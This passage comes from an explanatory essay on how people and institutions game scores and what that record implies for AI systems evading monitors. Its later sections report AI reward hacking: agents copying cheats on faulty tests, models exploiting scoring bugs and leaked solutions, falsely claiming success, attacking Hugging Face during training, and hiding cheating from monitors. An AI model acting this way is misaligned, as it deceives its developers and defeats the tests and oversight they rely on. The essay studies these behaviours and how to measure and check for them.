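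How easy a score is to game better explains how often people game it. An English school could enter pupils for a short computing course without breaking any rules, and a Colombian official who controlled the answers could change them. Medicare insurers already had the medical records, and *Who's Gaming the System?* notes that penalties for reporting diagnoses that patients don't have are rare. To rent a credit history, by contrast, a borrower had to find a stranger with an excellent account who would accept a fee and trust the arrangement.

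But this explanation is partly circular, because we may call a tactic difficult only because nobody used it for a long time. Adding someone to a credit card was simple enough in 1985, and people did it for their relatives. Matching strangers was harder, and a firm could do this for many customers at once.

Intermediaries help explain how gaming spreads more than how it starts. Some schools were already using the computing course when the PiXL network promoted it, and its use then grew quickly. But ambulance trusts and Colombian officials gamed scores without such a firm, and in Colombia the central government itself handed out the formula.

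There are too few cases to separate the three factors statistically. A reasonable guess is that people start gaming a score quickly when they already control what affects it, and slowly when they need someone else's cooperation, unless an intermediary arranges that cooperation.

### Rates with different denominators

The frequencies vary even more than the lags, mostly because researchers counted different things.

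| What they counted | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| New York scores that teachers raised past a cutoff | 44% | Scores close enough to a cutoff |
| The same raised scores | Nearly 6% | All core exams |
| Chicago classes where staff cheated | 4–5% a year | Classes in the tested grades |
| Ambulance trusts that altered response times | 33% | Ambulance trusts |
| Hospital trusts that deliberately misreported waiting lists | 7% | 41 trusts that auditors visited |
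| Schools that entered over 95% of pupils for the computing course | About 6% | English secondary schools |
| Institutions that admitted sending in wrong data | Under 0.1% a year | Schools in the U.S. News rankings |
| People whose insurers coded more than Medicare's deduction allowed for | 84% | Medicare Advantage enrollees |

Averaging these numbers would be meaningless. The two New York figures describe the same behaviour by the same teachers, but the figure for scores near a cutoff is more than seven times the figure for all scores, because most pupils scored nowhere near a cutoff. The U.S. News figure includes only cases that were admitted.

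The size of the unit also matters. Suppose 4.5% of classes cheat each year and a school has 15 classes. If cheating is spread at random, the chance that at least one class in the school cheats is

1 − 0.955¹⁵ = 50%

The measured rate of cheating depends on whether a study counts classes or whole institutions. If 4.5% of classes cheated and were scattered randomly among schools, half of all schools could contain a cheating class. The actual share would be lower, since cheating tends to cluster in certain schools. Because the units differ, comparing Chicago's 4–5% of classes with England's 33% of ambulance trusts doesn't tell us where staff were more honest.

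The most useful denominator depends on the question. New York's 44% is better for predicting what people do when they have a clear chance to change a result, and its 6% is better for estimating how many results are wrong. The 84% for Medicare isn't well suited to either purpose, because it counts everyone covered by an insurer above a threshold, no matter how far above it the insurer was. Insurers varied widely. Eight coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare in 2024, while 16% of enrollees were in plans that coded so little that the deduction left the plans underpaid.

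### Scores that people left alone

Some scores attract little gaming. Bonus schemes for teachers in Israel and New York had no detectable effect on manipulation, New York's tests for younger pupils showed no bunching, and most of the Indonesian survey questions didn't measurably change what households reported later.

The reasons seem to differ. Teachers of New York's younger pupils couldn't change the marks, whereas the Israeli teachers may have had chances they didn't take. Some organisations report results that damage them. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital trust, St George's, that twice drew attention to a run of bad outcomes in its heart and lung transplant programme, then suspended the programme before the government could act.

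An organisation that shows no sign of one kind of gaming may still practise another. Two-thirds of ambulance trusts showed no sign of altering response times, but some could still have been generous in deciding which calls were life-threatening. The Israeli and New York bonus schemes provide better evidence because researchers could compare teachers who had the incentive with teachers who didn't. They show that adding an incentive doesn't always add gaming, although New York's teachers were already inflating marks for other reasons.

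### Six kinds of tactic

Nearly all known tactics for gaming scores change one of six things, though the details can be inventive. One example is Atlanta's plastic transparencies with the right answers marked on them.

| What the tactic changes | Example from education | Example from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | More lessons on topics that usually come up | Extra hospital staff while officials are measuring |
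| Who is counted | Exempting weak pupils | Keeping patients in ambulances outside |
| Which measure is used | An easy computing course in place of a GCSE | Putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds |
| Whose history is shown | Paying researchers to list another university | Renting a place on an old credit card |
| The record | Altering answer sheets | Altering ambulance times |
| The rule | Law schools winning full credit for jobs they fund | Soviet managers holding back to get an easier target |

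Some practices fit more than one row. When an insurer adds a diagnosis, for example, it changes its effort if it finds a real one in an old file, but falsifies the record if it makes one up.

Trying to change the rule isn't necessarily gaming, because the people a score measures may have a good case. The law schools had one, and so did the lenders who told FICO that ignoring spouses' accounts could break the law. Soviet factories are a clearer example of gaming. Planners based each factory's next target on its last result, so managers had a reason to avoid doing too well. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's 1958 remark that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

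Designers often had ample warning that their scores would be gamed. Nove's account of Soviet industry described much of what English hospitals would do more than 40 years later, including neglecting whatever had no target. Campbell, and later Holmström and Milgrom, had explained why teachers would concentrate on tested work. Brin and Page had seen website owners abuse keywords before Google began ranking pages by links. Ofsted, discussing the computing course, called "gaming" a recent term for an old practice.

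According to *Projected Coding Intensity In Medicare Advantage Could Increase Medicare Spending*, an approach introduced in 2004 treated private enrollees as no sicker overall than similar people in traditional Medicare, so extra coding could not raise total spending. Officials later abandoned this safeguard. The article estimated that, under fairly conservative assumptions, extra coding would cost about $200 billion over ten years, and that returning to the 2004 approach could largely solve the problem.

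Rented credit histories are the best example of a tactic that designers had little reason to expect. The 1975 rule was about married women, and nobody writing it was likely to foresee cardholders selling places on their cards to strangers. But the basic idea of showing a scorer someone else's record was hardly new.

Most people who game a score copy someone else, as most schools that used the computing course probably did. Sellers make much of the money from this imitation. Staufenberg reports that income at the company behind the course fell from £29 million to £26 million. The company blamed slower growth in the schools market once the course stopped counting. According to Dickens, it was already waiting for approval of a replacement on the day the government removed the course from its list.

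Competition can spread gaming even when nobody sells help with it. In a hypothetical example from MedPAC, two Medicare insurers cover the same people, whose care costs $900 a month each. One insurer records more diagnoses, so its average risk score is 1.03 instead of 0.97. It can then afford $52 a month in extra benefits for each member, compared with $15 for the other. The insurer that records fewer diagnoses will lose customers unless it cuts its costs or records more diagnoses too.

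Bevan and Hood expected something similar in hospitals, where honest managers would learn that honesty put them at a disadvantage and start gaming as well. They compare this to Gresham's law, the saying that bad money drives out good. Their evidence suggests that gaming was becoming more common, but it comes from separate inquiries that didn't follow the same managers over time.

### How long fixes last

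A scorer can remove an opportunity for gaming, or change the formula so that gaming is less rewarding. New York removed one when it stopped teachers from marking their own pupils' exams, and the inflated scores disappeared. England removed another when it stopped counting the computing course, and the substitute that some schools found attracted far fewer pupils in its first year.

The effects of changing a formula have mostly worn off faster. Scores on the new mathematics test in the unnamed American district were inflated within three years, and spam usually began returning to product search results before Google's next update.

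Medicare has the longest record. Between 2014 and 2016 it phased in a formula that dropped some of the diagnoses private insurers recorded unusually often. In 2024 it began phasing in another, known as V28. The table gives MedPAC's estimates of extra coding and its cost after the standard deduction.

| Year | Extra coding | Cost after deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10% | $7 billion |
| 2016 | 8% | $4 billion |
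| 2018 | 10% | $7 billion |
| 2020 | 12% | $13 billion |
| 2023 | 17% | $38 billion |
| 2024 | 14% | $33 billion |
| 2026, projected | 10% | $22 billion |

By 2018, two years after the earlier formula was fully in place, the extra coding was back to its 2015 level, and it kept growing after that. Insurers could keep searching records for the diagnoses that still paid, so they didn't have to invent anything.

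V28 goes further. For example, one old tactic was to record diabetes with complications because it paid more than diabetes without them, but V28 pays the same for both. MedPAC expected insurers to adapt quickly, as they had during the earlier change, and estimated that V28 would reduce extra coding in 2024 by 6.9 percentage points compared with the old formula. The actual difference was 8.8 points, so insurers adapted more slowly than expected in the first year, if they adapted at all. The projection for 2026 does not specifically account for insurers learning the new formula. Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn’t Over* warns that the decline is not guaranteed and very high levels of coding are still possible.

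The standard deduction has a different weakness, which is that Medicare lowers every private plan's scores by the same 5.9%, however the plan codes. Suppose two insurers have members who should score 1.00. One codes as traditional Medicare would and ends up with 0.94, while the other codes 20% more and ends up with 1.13. The deduction recovers some of the money, but it penalises insurers that don't code extra and leaves the reward for those that do almost unchanged. MedPAC calculates that a 9.3% deduction would cancel the average effect in 2026, but it would also increase the penalty for restrained insurers.

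From 2027, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, will also remove an opportunity for gaming by ignoring diagnoses that insurers find in old records and don't link to a visit or other treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments as CMS Backs Off* reports that this should reduce average payments by 1.5%, even though CMS exempted people who change insurers. Brookings (2026), a think tank, warns that the saving could be smaller if insurers report most of the same diagnoses in other ways, for instance by arranging for a doctor to see the patient and record the condition again.

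Removing an opportunity to game a score seems to have a lasting effect when no similar opportunity remains. New York's teachers lost all access to their pupils' exams, but English schools still had three open slots to fill, and Medicare's insurers will still have patients, doctors and a payment for each diagnosis. If the scorer removes only one of many options, the result may be closer to that of changing the formula.

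The evidence that fixes last also covers a short period. The New York results include only the first year of central marking in every school, so they don't show whether anyone later found a way around it.

### Two opposite biases

The known cases make gaming look more common and more dramatic than it is, because they aren't a random sample of scores. Journalists write about a school that cheated with plastic transparencies and razor blades, and are unlikely to write about one that reported its results honestly. Researchers also prefer to study places where they expect to find gaming.

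Known cases can understate how common gaming is, because some of it goes undetected. English auditors found nine trusts that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Three had been doing it for about three years or longer, and five of the nine cases came to light only because of outside pressure. Similar adjustments at trusts that faced no such pressure may have gone unnoticed.

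Suppose people game 30 of 100 scores, and investigators discover 10 of those 30. A book about the discovered cases would describe gaming in every chapter, while an official who divided discoveries by the number of scores would report a rate of 10%. Readers couldn't learn the true rate, 30%, from either one.

The lags are also biased in both directions. Slow detection makes them look too long, because the first documented case is rarely the first case. Leaving out scores that nobody has gamed yet makes them look too short. If people exploit five openings after two years and leave another five alone for twenty, the average lag among the known cases is two years, which is a poor prediction for a new opening. A list of known cases made in 2006 would have left out rented credit histories.

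Estimates of how often scores are gamed are most reliable when researchers examine a whole population without waiting for a complaint. The Chicago, New York, Colombian and Medicare studies came close to this, so their rates deserve more weight than a count of scandals. But they still cover places where someone already had reason to look, and they can detect only gaming that leaves a pattern in the data.

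Scorers could reduce the uncertainty by checking a random sample of results every year, but they may not want to know. Bevan and Hood pointed out that English ministers benefited when reported waiting times fell, and had little reason to pay for audits that might cast doubt on the improvement. They called the lack of checks an "audit hole" and thought it was growing. When they wrote, the government was planning to replace star ratings with a system that relied more on hospitals' self-assessments, and had moved responsibility for checking the data to a commission with no staff based in hospitals.

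## What the human record can say about AI systems evading monitors

The human cases could also supply a base rate for AI systems, meaning how often an event happens in a defined class of comparable cases. AI developers use monitors, which are people or programs that check a system's outputs or actions for misbehaviour. A monitor gives scores, as a credit bureau does, and might rate how suspicious each action looks. The developer blocks the action, investigates it or retrains the model if the rating is above some cutoff. People and institutions often adapt to scores that have consequences, so it seems reasonable to expect AI systems to adapt to monitors.

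How much this argument proves depends on which event the base rate describes.

### Somebody somewhere, or a given model

That somebody somewhere games a score is a much weaker claim than that a given party does. Suppose each party has a 5% chance of gaming a score. If 100 parties act independently, the chance that at least one of them games it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

Nearly every important score could have a gaming scandal even if 95% of the people and institutions it measured did not game it.

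A developer may also run 100 copies of one model, but they shouldn't be treated like 100 schools because they all have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. In the extreme case, all 100 copies do the same thing.

| Who faces the score | Average number gaming it | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| One party | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 independent parties | 0.5 | 40% |
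| 100 independent parties | 5 | 99.4% |
| 100 copies that always act alike | 5 | 5% |

The last two rows have the same average but very different risks. Among 100 independent parties, an investigator will nearly always have a few early cases to find. With identical copies, there is a 95% chance that nothing happens and a 5% chance that all 100 fail together. But a developer who catches one copy learns about the other 99, whereas Chicago learned much less about its other teachers from catching one.

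Real copies fall between these extremes, because models choose their words partly at random and work on different tasks. They can also influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test rejected correct code, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

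Only 7% of agents using one OpenAI model cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, about a third of the agents who saw them still cheated. Warnings worked better than rejection. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one honest agent posted a warning and two after a second warning.

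These figures are better evidence of how readily cheating spreads than of how often it starts, because cheating was the only way to pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

A collection of scandals can't establish how often people game scores. A list of 20 gamed scores looks the same whether people game 1% of scores or 90% of them, and a list of alarming AI incidents has the same limitation. Such lists do show what is possible and which tactics to look for.

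### How AI systems differ from people

Unlike a teacher who alters answer sheets, an AI model can start gaming a score without intending to, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. AI researchers call this reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated boat that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing its race. Another program, built to detect pneumonia on chest scans, learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common.

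A simplified calculation shows how quickly training could spread such behaviour. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts at a task, and cheating earns full marks 90% of the time. Honest work earns full marks with probability h. After each round of training, the model cheats as often as cheating appeared among the last round's successful attempts. If p is the share of attempts that involve cheating, the next share is

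0.9p ÷ (0.9p + h(1 − p))

| Rounds of training | Cheating on hard tasks (h = 20%) | Cheating on easy tasks (h = 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 4% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 48% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 95% | 1.8% |

Real training is more complicated, but the model's behaviour would move in the same direction. Cheating hardly spreads on easy tasks, where it has little advantage, but on hard tasks it takes over within five rounds without anyone planning it. Rogero reports that adding a monitor's verdicts to the training signal can reduce visible cheating while teaching models to conceal the rest.

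There is some evidence of this drift in real models. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the evaluation company Apollo Research, mentions the company's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that as training by trial and reward continued, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users had asked for.

AI systems can also adapt much faster than people. Where the dates are known, people usually took between one and four years. A school gets only one set of exam results a year, while a model in training can make thousands of attempts and get a score for each. According to Rogero, in July 2026 OpenAI closed security holes that its models had been exploiting during training, and the models found another opening within days. They then attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests. Successful tactics are also easy to copy, because every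 copy of a model has whatever the original learned, whereas English schools heard about the computing course from a network.

Other differences favour the scorer. A developer can run the same model thousands of times and change one detail, which nobody could do with a Chicago teacher. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, and found that adding one line saying an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

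Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, while exam markers have no comparable instrument. Vaid trained a probe, a small program that reads this activity, to recognise when a model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having permission, models that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and models that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is only a hint that acceptance worked like permission.

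A developer that finds a problem can retrain the model, but this may not fix it completely. Rogero describes Anthropic research in which learning to reward hack also made a model more prone to deception and sabotage. Further training removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

It's also unclear what a model has to gain. An ambulance manager could lose a job over bad figures, but a finished model may have no stake in a test unless the developer uses the result to train it again. Still, a habit can outlast the reward that produced it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models hard programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak, and nearly every model still looked for them. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui calls this a shortcut learned in training environments where the answers could be found. The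 Indonesian households that hid their televisions from a survey with no bearing on benefits are a rough human equivalent.

### Models that exploit their tests

Evaluators have now measured gaming in AI systems directly, although mostly in tests of ability rather than against monitors in everyday use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models were exploiting bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed they knew users did not want it, so misunderstanding the task can't be the whole explanation.

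The most useful figures come from counting every run. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), does this for the institute's cybersecurity tests. The models had to break into simulated systems and find a hidden string of characters, within set rules. An automated monitor looked for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. All the models attempted to cheat some of the time, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, each over 475 runs. AISI treats these as minimum estimates because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

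Rates in coding tests are often much higher. *Shortcutting the Fix* looked for attempts to use information that gave away the solution, on two sets of software problems. The table also includes figures that Rogero collected from other evaluators.

| Setting | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | 7.8–14.1% | Runs with a detected attempt |
| *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), ordinary instructions | 55.5–91.0% | Attempts to exploit leaked solutions |
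| The same, with an instruction to solve problems independently | 0.9–14.2% | Attempts to exploit leaked solutions |
| METR's early version of a test called MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.6 | About 80% | Attempts at the tasks that involved reward hacking |
| Cursor's review of a coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 63% | Successful solutions that the model had looked up |
| Transluce's review of real coding sessions | Nearly 2% | Severe cases of false claims of success or weakened checks |

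Averaging these rates would be meaningless, as with the human rates. The Cursor figure covers only successful runs, and Transluce counted only the worst cases in ordinary use. A test designer can also raise the rate by making honest success harder, or lower it by removing the leaked answers.

Instructions sometimes make a large difference. *Shortcutting the Fix* found that asking for an independent solution cut the rate by between 45 and 81 percentage points. But an earlier METR experiment, which Rogero reproduces, had little success. The model reward hacked 80% of the time with no special instruction, 80% when told "Please do not cheat", and 95% when asked to use methods the designer had probably intended. The studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear whether models have become more obedient or the later instruction was easier to follow.

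More capable models do not consistently cheat more. AISI found no clear trend, and the results of the studies in Rogero's survey conflict. AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than ability. But cheating by a more capable model could be harder to detect and do more damage, even if it is no more frequent.

Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

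### Prior or test

The strongest reason to use the human record is that it shows how people behaved when the stakes were real, over many years, including after scorers closed one loophole and left others open. A test can't easily reproduce that. The record is also available before anyone has tested a new model. Schools, hospitals, insurers and websites have adapted to being scored, and the AI evidence so far suggests that a developer would be wrong to assume that AI systems won't adapt to a monitor.

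The case for relying on direct tests is that the human record doesn't show how one model differs from another. In Vaid's experiments, some models cheated nearly every time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The human rates range from under 0.1% to 84%, depending on what researchers counted, so there is a precedent for almost any forecast. Testing a model on the job it will do avoids having to choose a precedent.

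The two can be combined. Suppose a developer takes a rate of 30% from the human cases and gives it as much weight as 20 test runs. That is like starting with 6 cheating runs out of 20 and then adding the test results:

estimated rate = (6 + cheating runs in tests) ÷ (20 + all test runs)

| Test results | Rate from tests alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | None | 30% |
| No cheating in 5 runs | 0% | 24% |
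| Cheating in 43 of 475 runs | 9.1% | 9.9% |

The human record still accounts for most of the estimate after five runs, but has little effect on it after 475. So the exact base rate isn't worth arguing about for long if developers can test the model easily and often.

The two exceptions are rare behaviour and models that behave differently when they are being tested. If a model does not cheat in any of 475 runs, its true rate of cheating could still be about 0.6%, or around 6,000 times in a million runs. If a model behaves differently when tested, more runs of the same test will not help. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR found the model's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR would worry that they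 had learned to avoid detection.

English hospitals reported shorter waits than their patients did. A fall in an AI model's rate of detected cheating could be just as misleading, so the developer needs an audit measure that was not used in training.

### Developers and leaderboards

AI developers are scored too, so the human record applies to them directly. Companies advertise their models' positions on public leaderboards. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes one of the best known, Chatbot Arena. Users typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The votes gave each model a score similar to a chess rating.

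*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena let a small group of companies privately test several versions of a model and submit only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real leaderboard confirmed that choosing among versions could help even when they were identical or nearly so.

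Because votes are noisy, a company can gain by testing identical copies of a model and publishing only the best score. Suppose ten copies all have a true score of 1,300, and each measured score is typically 10 points too high or too low. The best of the ten will score about 1,315 on average, a gain of 15 points by luck. If the versions really differ, some of the gain is genuine, because the company has picked a better model.

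LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that it invited every company to submit more models, and that one company submitting more than a rival did not mean the rival was treated unfairly. That answers the complaint about access, at least for companies that can afford to build many versions, but it doesn't solve the statistical problem. If every company tested ten versions and published only the best score, all the scores would be too high. LMArena could fix this by ignoring the votes from private testing and scoring the chosen version on new votes.

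*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* also warns that companies can fit models to the kinds of questions and answers popular on the site. This is the same problem as teaching to a predictable test.

### Assessors from outside

New York stopped the inflation of exam marks by having teachers from other schools grade the exams. A developer's own safety tests raise a similar concern, because bad results could delay a profitable product. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside assessors, which is partly similar to New York's solution.

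Anthropic announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Сизов (2026) reports that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools (*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

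In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) said that METR had freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Byrne (2026), the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked the company in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, to let the committee see the full report in confidence. The request seems reasonable because commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to stop anyone else from checking the evidence than it is to keep the evidence unpublished.

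OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining models during and after training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

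Critics told NPR that the arrangement gave assessors much less than the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, objected that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

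In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before the access began, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is the hardest to answer. In New York the outside teachers decided the mark, and a school could not remove them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's assessors can publish a critical report, but the company still decides whether to release the model.
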